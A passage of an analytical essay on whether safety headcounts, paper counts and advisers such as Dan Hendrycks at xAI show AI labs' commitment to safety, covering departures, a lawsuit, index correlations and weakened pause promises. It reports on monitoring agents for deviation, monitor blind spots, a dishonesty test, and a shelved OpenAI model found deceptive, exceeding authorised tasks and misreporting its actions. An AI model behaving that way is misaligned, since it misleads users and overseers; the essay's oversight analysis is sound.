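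- In October 2026 Digital Market Reports, in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, covered the departure of David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

The post of head of preparedness, which covers severe risks from new models, has also changed hands repeatedly. Longterm Wiki puts the number of holders since 2024 at three in one place and four in another.

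These events don't show that safety research at OpenAI stopped. In its 2026 survey answer, the company named Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as the leaders of its safety systems and alignment work, and listed eight subteams and projects. One of them is automating alignment research, which was the Superalignment team's central plan. The number of OpenAI papers in the AI Safety Index rose from 2 in 2023 to 12 in 2024, the year the Superalignment team was dissolved. Some of those papers were probably by people who had left OpenAI by the time the papers were counted.

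### Computing power, authority and turnover

A headcount doesn't show whether safety researchers have enough computing power. Researchers at a frontier lab need it to train and test models, so the same 25 people can be productive one year and nearly idle the next. The Superalignment team had able researchers and famous leaders, but its most important complaint was about computing power. Some people therefore want labs to report the computing power or money they give to safety, as well as the number of jobs.

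Safety researchers have debated online what ten committed people could achieve inside a careless lab. Some expected the group to obtain more computing power than its size would suggest, because many of its requests would be plainly reasonable, such as monitoring how the company's staff use a model. Others replied that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody else's work harder, and that ten researchers picked at random would accomplish little. Both sides thought that the choice of people mattered, but a headcount falls by one whether a lab loses its chief scientist or a new recruit.

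Authority over releases matters even more, and hiring more safety staff does not provide it. A lab can employ 100 people to test its models and ignore every result. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess the risks of using a new model internally before staff across the company start using it. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

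A headcount can miss turnover. If a lab with 30 safety researchers loses 14 and hires 14, it still has 30, but nearly half of them are new. They have to learn how the lab's systems work, and they may lack the standing to object to a launch. The lab may also have chosen replacements who won't complain as their predecessors did.

Researchers who move between labs also distort comparisons. When Leike and Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic, each move widened the gap between the two companies' headcounts by two, while the industry gained nobody. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon also left OpenAI for Anthropic. In September 2026 he quit the industry and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. His arrival and departure cancel out in Anthropic's staff total, although his departure should count against the company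 if his arrival counted in its favour.

People leave AI companies for different reasons, and those reasons matter as much as the number who leave. A former OpenAI employee said in an online discussion that the untrustworthiness of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but that its safety policies were not. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and described joining METR because independent checks could change companies' incentives. Sometimes safety work moves out of the company. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba went to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, to lead its work on AI resilience. A count of the company's staff would miss this work, which is a core part of the foundation's plan to invest at least $1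 billion in the year from March 2026.

### Work done by AI

Leike expected headcounts to become a poor measure of safety work. In August 2023 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Superalignment team had about 20 people and would probably not pass 100 within its four years. He expected the real growth to come from AI systems doing the work of millions of extra researchers.

Growth on that scale has not happened, but AI systems already do much of the work at the leading labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median researcher's AI use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but the sum is comparable to the cost of employing another researcher.

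The work that AI agents do is hard to express in full-time equivalents (FTEs). OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An alignment researcher who mostly does tasks that agents do well might accomplish several times as much as before, while a colleague who works on theory might gain little.

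Suppose one lab has 20 safety researchers whose AI budgets triple what each can do, and another has 40 with no AI budget. The first lab's researchers get as much done as 60 unaided people, but its headcount is half the second's. The ratio of safety to capabilities staff would avoid this problem if everyone in a lab had equal access to AI. But if a lab gives its capabilities teams five times as much AI budget per person as its safety teams, the ratio makes its priorities look far more balanced than they are.

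Some safety work is now partly automated. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models reviews the activity of its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and raises an alert when an agent seems to depart from what the user wanted. Doing this by hand would take a very large staff, but a survey of technical FTEs counts only the people who built and maintain the system.

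AI labour is also much easier than human labour to move off safety work. A lab that moves 20 researchers from safety to products has to persuade them, and some may resign or talk to journalists, as happened at OpenAI. To move thousands of agents, it only has to change their instructions and its computing budget, and nobody outside would find out. As AI does more of the research, a steady headcount will become weaker evidence that a lab's safety effort is steady.

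### Whether safety staff should stay

Safety researchers disagree about whether people who care about safety should work at frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged them to leave. He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that LawZero lacked time and people. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

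*Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes a harsher case against working at the labs. It says that every frontier lab's strategic goal is AI that can improve itself, and that research which doesn't serve this goal rarely survives there. Labs can even use tests for dangerous capabilities as targets for improving a model's performance. On this view, a growing safety team may actually be doing capabilities work under a more reputable name.

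Bengio conceded that there were real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. Benton described colleagues at Anthropic who felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Staff who stay can also speak out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning Coxon gave on resigning.

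Scott Alexander made the fullest case for staying at AI companies in a post against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a coordinated worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. He argues that without one, many of the hopeful outcomes depend on companies having safety-minded people inside them, and a campaign that persuades those people to quit would remove them from where they matter most.

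Mowshowitz accepts that a pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he doubts the rest. He thinks that resignations with a public warning do work, and that reasonable calls to stop probably help even if the race goes on. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the alternative, in which the "good" companies race ahead and then use their lead for safety, is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race.

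A headcount records each full-time safety researcher at a lab as one full-time equivalent (FTE), whether or not they can change what the lab does. The argument for staying is stronger for those who can. A researcher with a large computing budget and a say over releases gives up much more by leaving than one whose requests for chips go unanswered, who may do more good at a place like METR or LawZero.

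If many people followed Bengio's advice, safety headcounts would fall even at labs that had not changed, and perhaps fastest at labs that had hired the most people who cared about safety. A steady headcount is also ambiguous, because people may stay at a lab without trusting it. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and decided to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as they could.

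A lab's safety headcount could also jump because of a pause in its other work. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposed that a lab stop its capabilities research on its own terms and resume if its rivals did not follow. The lab would move the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It might double its safety staff in a month without hiring anyone, but the training runs it gave up would be much better evidence of its commitment than the new headcount.

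## Safety advisers without authority: Dan Hendrycks at xAI

An outside safety adviser usually works part-time and may not belong to any team, so a count of safety staff can miss them. But outsiders may take a famous adviser's appointment as a sign that a company is serious about safety. xAI is a good test of that assumption. When Elon Musk launched the company in July 2023, its website named a single adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who was already one of the most prominent people warning that AI could cause human extinction.

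### How Hendrycks came to advise xAI

Hendrycks earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley and founded the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit where most of the team behind the safetywashing study worked. In May 2023 the center published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it, according to TIME's 2023 profile of him.

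Around the same time, the center warned in its newsletter, which Hendrycks edited, that a new AI company from Musk would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks's recruitment began when he emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company would approach safety. He raised the problem of competition when he first met Musk, who, he said, "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". Hendrycks stood by the warning after he joined. He expected Musk's wealth to make xAI a leading company anyway, and preferred to advise it on making its systems as safe as possible.

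Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, and continued to run the center. VentureBeat called the appointment "the clearest sign yet" that four famous labs, now including xAI, were bringing fears of extinction to the mainstream public. xAI was days old and had no product or safety research, so there was little else to judge it by. Some of the researchers VentureBeat quoted thought that talk of extinction distracted from more immediate harms, so the appointment would not have reassured them.

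Hendrycks took a similar post in November 2024 at Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quoted him as saying that Scale paid 12 times as much as xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1", and that he held no equity in companies he advised. Earlier that year he had helped to draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, while he was an investor in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models. Critics said the bill would create demand for such tools, and Hendrycks responded that he would divest and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

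It is unclear whether Hendrycks still advises xAI in late 2026. A contributor page for a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), listed the role in April 2025, and a former employee's lawsuit describes him as active at the company that September. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) identified Hendrycks only as the center's executive director. The center's own press release would naturally identify him that way even if he still advised xAI.

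Hendrycks has said more about why he took the role than about what it involves. Neither he nor xAI seems to have published a list of his duties, and most of what we know about his work there comes from the lawsuit.

### What an unpaid adviser costs a company

Having no shares removes a conflict of interest. If an adviser owns 0.1% of a company worth $200 billion, the stake is worth $200 million, and a delayed launch that lowers the company's value by 1% costs the adviser $2 million. An adviser without shares can recommend the delay without losing money.

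xAI paid Hendrycks $3 in salary for three years of advice, so the appointment was not a costly signal when xAI made it, and even a large salary would hardly have changed that. An appointment shows more commitment if the company gives the adviser power over its decisions, because the company then risks losing time or revenue when the adviser objects.

Even a powerless adviser, if famous, can badly embarrass a company by resigning in protest, and a company that planned to ignore all advice might not want to take that risk. Appointing such an adviser therefore resembles CSET's idea of tying one's hands. This works only if the adviser is free to explain the resignation, and the terms of any confidentiality agreement between Hendrycks and xAI are not public.

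How much outsiders can learn from an adviser's staying also depends on how readily he would quit. Suppose they think a lab is equally likely to heed its adviser or ignore him, and that he has a 10% chance of resigning within a year if heeded and 50% if ignored. If he is still there after a year, the probability that the lab heeds him rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. But an adviser who thinks it better to be inside even a careless lab might have only a 15% chance of resigning when ignored. His staying would then raise the probability to just 51%. Hendrycks's reason for joining xAI puts him closer to the second case, so his staying through 2025 is weak evidence of whether the company listened to him.

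Besides money, the wish to keep access to a company can compromise an adviser. Someone who resigns loses that access and any chance of influencing the company later, which can be a reason to keep criticism private. After the appointment, one critic in an online discussion among safety researchers argued that the Center for AI Safety had become a public representative of the whole field, and that a link to xAI would make it look less neutral. The critic added that if xAI turned out to be interested mainly in safetywashing, help from such a prominent organisation would make the problem worse.

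### What would give an adviser power

An adviser needs information to form a judgement and some way to make the company act on it. The table lists four powers that would help, and the public evidence that Hendrycks had them.

| Power | What it allows | Evidence at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models and test results | Finding problems without relying on what managers choose to mention | Some: he knew that xAI had tested Grok 4, and reportedly studied Grok's biases with an employee |
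| Right to be consulted | Raising objections before a decision, when changes are still cheap | None of a right, though he reportedly gave warnings |
| Right to publish dissent | Making it embarrassing to ignore good advice | None |
| Veto, or power to delay a release | Stopping a launch even if executives disagree | None |

Companies generally give up more by granting the powers further down the table. They give up the least by granting access, which is the only power with any public evidence behind it. Access takes some staff time and creates a risk of leaks, while a veto can cost months of revenue.

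OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more formal power. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. That September, the company made it an independent board committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general set out the committee's authority to require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that OpenAI's leaders can override.

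Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether the committee had ever used its power to stop a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee also depends on company leaders for much of its information. Still, outsiders can ask whether OpenAI followed its own procedure, and a state attorney general has a written statement to hold the company to. xAI has not published a procedure that involves Hendrycks, so outsiders cannot ask the same about his role.

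Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan, the company whose shares Hendrycks said he would give up. An adviser without authority can be free of financial ties while someone with authority has business interests in the same industry. A company that wanted to show commitment would try to provide both independence and authority.

Research on universities suggests that a senior title alone may change little. *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring* (Bradley, Garven and colleagues, 2018) used data from 2001 to 2016 to compare hiring by race and ethnicity before and after American universities appointed an executive to promote diversity. Diversity was already growing at these universities, and the study found no significant evidence that the appointments affected that growth, though an effect could have been too small to detect. Academic departments usually choose whom to hire,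 so a diversity officer, like an adviser without a veto, has to persuade the people who make the decision.

Appointments can work better when they come with clear responsibility. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 private workplaces over three decades. Making particular people or committees responsible for diversity led to the broadest gains in diversity among managers, while diversity training was among the least effective measures. AI safety is a very different problem, but this finding is a reason to ask what a safety adviser is responsible for before crediting a company for the appointment.

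### xAI's safety work in 2025

xAI has no papers in the AI Safety Index's count. Hendrycks has published a good deal of safety research in the same period, but he did it at the Center for AI Safety, so it rightly doesn't add to xAI's total. A reader who associates his research with xAI could still get the impression that the company is more active in the field than it is.

xAI's main public safety document is its risk management framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other labs promised to be open about how they assessed the risks of their models. xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025 that covered only future models it was not yet developing, and said an updated version would follow within three months. The final version is dated 20 August, more than three months late.

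The final framework shows one possible sign of Hendrycks's influence. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, xAI chose MASK, a test he helped create at the Center for AI Safety with researchers from Scale AI. In MASK, a model is first asked a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressured to lie, and the two answers are compared. xAI said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on the test was below 50%.

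xAI may well have chosen MASK because Hendrycks, one of its creators, recommended it, but the test is public and xAI's staff could have found it themselves. The limit is lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass. Even if Hendrycks influenced the choice of test, he may not have influenced the limit, which matters more because it determines whether xAI has to hold a model back.

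xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, between the draft and the final framework, without a system card. When a critic claimed that the company had not tested the model for dangerous capabilities, Hendrycks answered publicly that it had. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that he gave no details of the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and questioned whether xAI had done the tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but these are the questions a system card should answer.

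Hendrycks's reply is good evidence that he had some access, because he knew about tests that xAI had not described publicly. It also shows how an adviser's reputation can substitute for disclosure. Readers who trusted Hendrycks had reason to believe that the tests had taken place, but they had no way to know the results. xAI published a model card for Grok 4, also dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release.

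Norman Mu, who led the safety team, was the staff member most closely associated with these documents. In a farewell post, he listed the team's milestones as the first official risk management framework, the first model cards and several rounds of safety training. His account shows that xAI did safety work that the paper count missed. It also means that Mu's team, which had formal responsibility, may have produced these documents without much help from Hendrycks.

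With only the four safety staff that xAI reported in July 2025, a single resignation could remove a quarter of the group.

### The departures

By February 2026, Mu had left, as had Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. The co-founder Jimmy Ba announced his departure that month. Nolan (2026) wrote in *X-odus* that Ba had led xAI's research and safety efforts. Nolan also reported that the company had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks, and that half of its founding team had left in total.

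Some former employees told The Verge they were unhappy with xAI's approach to safety. One of them called safety a "dead org" there, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites two former employees, one of whom said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. All of these claims come from anonymous sources in one news investigation. The sources may also have been frustrated for other reasons, since they complained that xAI was struggling to catch up with its rivals.

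Musk said a reorganisation had required the company to part with some people. MediaPost's *Anthropic, xAI Execs Disconnect From AI Ethical Concerns To Face Reality* quotes him as writing that there were "very few regretted departures". He replied to the criticism over safety that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026).

Musk's reply is reasonable in one respect. A separate safety team can become isolated, and engineers may leave every safety problem to it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it spread its Superalignment team across the company. But even if everybody is responsible for safety, somebody has to run the dangerous-capability tests and have the authority to stop a launch when a model fails. Musk's reply would be more convincing if xAI had said who has these responsibilities.

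In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that it had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company did not return the institute's survey for that edition of its report, so secrecy could explain part of the finding. That explanation is less likely because xAI has a history of losing safety staff.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The most detailed account of Hendrycks's work at xAI comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. Kim says that Ba fired him for raising safety concerns. The description below is based on Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which Kim's lawyers filed in a California court. The complaint gives only Kim's side, and Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported his claims as allegations.

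Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. Before joining, he asked to speak to Hendrycks and co-founder Guodong Zhang about the company's approach to safety, and he says these conversations were important to his decision. That December, he complained to Hendrycks and Ba that safety had too few resources and too little support. The following month, he told Hendrycks he was worried that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons.

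Kim says that Ba called AI safety "useless" when Kim, Hendrycks and others raised concerns and asked for stronger measures. Ba allegedly said that AI would kill everyone anyway and that he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. If these allegations are true and Nolan's description of Ba's job is right, the person in charge of safety at xAI did not believe in it. An outsider who knew only that a co-founder led the company's safety work would have concluded that he considered it important.

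In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok had political biases and treated racial groups differently. Kim felt that such a sensitive project needed approval from Keiran Paster, who led one of the research teams, even though he was already working with the company's safety adviser, and he got that approval first. In July, after Grok praised Hitler in public posts, Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He says he then confirmed that the latest model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups. He presented his findings to Hendrycks, the safety team and the head of the legal department, and later to Musk.

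Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work in the week of 15 September. That Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room and told him the safety project was not working out. Kim brought Hendrycks into the meeting by phone, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for firing Kim. Ba had Kim end the call, then fired him. Later that night, Hendrycks phoned Kim to say he had argued with Ba again and that Ba had kept changing his reason for the firing. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply. Most of the safety team then left the company, according to the complaint.

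On this account, Hendrycks had plenty of contact with staff, knew about their concerns, and worked on a project with one of them, whom he defended. But he could not protect a colleague's job or, as far as the complaint shows, make xAI adopt a safeguard that Ba opposed.

Kim is not a neutral witness. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks founded, made him its president on 2 June 2026, a week before he sued. This could make him generous to Hendrycks, who looks better if he fought and lost than if he stayed silent. Kim also has money at stake, since he says that xAI fired him partly to stop him from receiving shares.

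California's whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations to the government, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The complaint lists Hendrycks among the "xAI leaders and executives" who received Kim's reports. Kim's lawyers therefore have some reason to make Hendrycks sound more senior than he was, but they don't need to rely on him, because Kim says he also complained to Ba and Musk.

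The complaint also presents Musk more favourably than the former employees who spoke to The Verge. It says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. In August 2025 Musk allegedly had to step in when Ba misdescribed a new coding model to avoid tests required by European law. Both accounts could be partly right. Musk may want tests for biological weapons but dislike restrictions on Grok's political or sexual content. In that case, an adviser mainly concerned about extinction could have had Musk's sympathy on some questions and no support on others.

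### Hidden influence or borrowed credibility

Hendrycks may have had influence that outsiders could not see. He could have persuaded Musk in private, stopped bad ideas early or helped the safety team get its framework published. When such advice succeeds, outsiders often see only that the company made a sensible decision.

Musk's support for SB 1047 in August 2024 fits this reading. The bill would have imposed duties on xAI as well as its competitors, and several large AI companies opposed it. Musk's safety adviser, Hendrycks, had helped write it. But Musk had called for AI regulation for years before he met Hendrycks, so he might have supported the bill anyway.

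Another reading is that the title made xAI look more responsible without changing what it did. The appointment brought favourable attention before the company had done any safety work. It also seems to have helped recruit Kim, who wanted to work somewhere that took safety seriously and found his conversation with Hendrycks important. Kim went on to build tools that became central to xAI's research on making Grok more capable. If his account is accurate, the company then dismissed him over his safety work.

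Both readings can be partly true. The evidence suggests that Hendrycks had some influence over which problems people studied, and perhaps over which tests xAI used. There is much less evidence that he affected decisions that would have delayed the company or cost it money. Even the framework and the model card are weak evidence of his influence, because xAI had made an international promise and was being publicly criticized for missing its own deadline.

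xAI's record doesn't show what would have happened without him. Its safety work might have been worse still, and a company with little interest in safety may be where a good adviser can do the most. That would justify Hendrycks's decision to take the post, but it wouldn't make the post evidence of xAI's commitment.

The most useful evidence would be a record of what Hendrycks recommended and what xAI did in response. The number of recommendations it accepted would not be enough, because a company could accept eight of an adviser's ten recommendations that were easy to adopt and reject the two that would delay a launch. Its acceptance rate would be 80%, but it would have given up nothing important for safety. A single documented case in which xAI postponed a profitable release because Hendrycks objected would be stronger evidence of his influence than eight easy changes.

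Hendrycks's contract would show whether he had a right to see test results and whether he could criticise the company publicly. He could also describe his influence, if he is free to, and other former members of the safety team could confirm or dispute his account. Kim's lawsuit may make some of the internal messages public if it reaches trial, but a settlement would probably keep them private.

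## Whether the numbers predict how labs behave

Counts of safety papers are public and easy to compile and compare. Anyone can check a figure in the AI Safety Index against the list of papers. The counts also separate labs that publish safety research from labs that publish none.

That division matches other differences between the labs. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute looked for public plans to monitor the AI systems that companies use internally for signs of acting against their developers' wishes. It found such practices or promises at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, the four labs with the most papers, and no public plan at the other five companies. The three labs with the most papers were also the only ones where it found mentoring or funding programmes for outside safety researchers. Google DeepMind's fund, for example, distributes between $5 million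 and $15 million a year. Paper counts alone would have predicted most of these differences.

### Paper counts and index scores

The institute's overall scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). Here they are next to the paper counts:

| Company | Papers | Rank by papers | Score | Rank by score | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
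| OpenAI | 28 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 9 | 4 | 1.32 | 4 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | 6 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 7.5 | 0.88 | 5 | 6.25 |
| xAI | 0 | 7.5 | 0.65 | 7 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 7.5 | 0.47 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 0 | 7.5 | 0.33 | 9 | 2.25 |

The four labs with no papers share places 6 to 9, so each gets the average rank of 7.5. The squared differences add up to 12, and Spearman's rank correlation is:

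ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) ÷ (9 × (9² − 1)) = 1 − 72 ÷ 720 = 0.90

A version of the formula that allows for ties also gives about 0.90.

That correlation is high, but it is weak evidence that paper counts predict conduct, because the experts who graded the companies had the counts when they graded. The counts probably had little direct effect on the overall score, since safety research is one of four indicators in one of six domains. If every indicator had equal weight, it would make up a twenty-fourth of the score. But the graders could weight the indicators as they liked, and a long list of papers may have improved their general impression of a lab.

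The scores also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that likes to publish will do well on both measures. And they are expert opinions, which people can dispute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

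Looking only at the domain on current harms, which covers benchmark results, user privacy, safety incidents and military work, reduces the overlap. Its grades have a rank correlation of about 0.83 with paper counts, even though paper counts are not among its indicators. The graders therefore probably did more than reward long publication lists. But money could explain much of the correlation, because rich labs can afford both more research and more capable models, which do better on many safety benchmarks.

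With only nine companies, one company can also change the result noticeably. Leaving out Z.ai raises the correlation to 0.95. Among the top three, where outsiders most want help telling companies apart, the correlation is only 0.5 because OpenAI and Google DeepMind swap places. At the bottom, the paper count doesn't distinguish Z.ai (which scored 0.88) from Mistral (0.33). Z.ai also scored slightly higher than Alibaba, which has four papers.

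The counts did little better at predicting changes in grades. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, OpenAI's count rose from 19 to 28, but its grade fell from C+ to C. Meta added three papers, and its grade rose from D to D+. The grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all fell while their counts stayed at zero. A count of zero may therefore predict a falling grade, but three cases are too few to be sure.

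### Promises to pause

A harder test is to compare publication counts with decisions that affect a lab's money, speed or freedom to act. Anthropic published 20 safety papers in 2025, more than any other lab, but in February 2026 it dropped its best-known safety promise.

Anthropic had made the promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will manage catastrophic risks. The company would pause the training of larger models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fell behind its ability to build them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the 2026 version the policy's most significant update yet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations:

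- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the case that worries many people most. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, but any company can do that, with or without a policy.

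Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

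These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

A lab that cares deeply about safety could accept this argument, and a lab that cares only about winning would find it convenient, so outsiders can't tell from the argument which kind of lab is making it. Anthropic had also anticipated competition. It says it recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time they were needed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke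 its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any lab worthless.

When Anthropic dropped the pause promise, it also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It accepted more scrutiny but kept more control over its speed. The dropped promise is probably stronger evidence about how committed the company is, because pausing would be a much larger sacrifice than publishing a report.

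Three other labs weakened similar promises, according to the Future of Life Institute:

| Lab | Papers | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Pause training or delay release if safety procedures fall behind | Delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | Put development or deployment on hold if safeguards are not ready | No promise to pause |
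| OpenAI | 28 | Deploy only models with a risk score of medium or below after safeguards | Halt development at the critical level until safeguards are specified, but possibly relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Meta | 9 | Stop development at the critical level | Continue development with safeguards |

These are the four labs with the most papers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have never published a safety framework, so they had no promise to weaken. xAI, which has no papers, did promise to shut down a system in some circumstances, though its record gives little reason to rely on that promise. So the paper counts indicate fairly well which labs made detailed promises, but are a poor guide to whether those labs would keep them.

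### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's safety work more closely than anyone counting papers could when they reviewed its *Risk Report* (2026). In that report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

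Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk could grow as models become more capable, however many safety papers Anthropic publishes.

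The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think that the company monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had published a collection of blind spots in AI monitors only a few months earlier. A lab can do good research on monitoring and still monitor its own systems poorly, for instance because the people who run those systems do not yet use the researchers' methods.

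The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. Letting an unflattering review appear in full is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, which paper counts also do not measure.

METR had much more access for two assessments it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.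 Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement.

### A model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI has fewer papers in the index than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and former safety staff have criticised it harshly. Yet in September 2026 it made one of the clearest known sacrifices for safety by any lab by confirming that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

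OpenAI had planned to release the model in October to power both ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI shelved it because it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised tasks and one on reporting what it had done.

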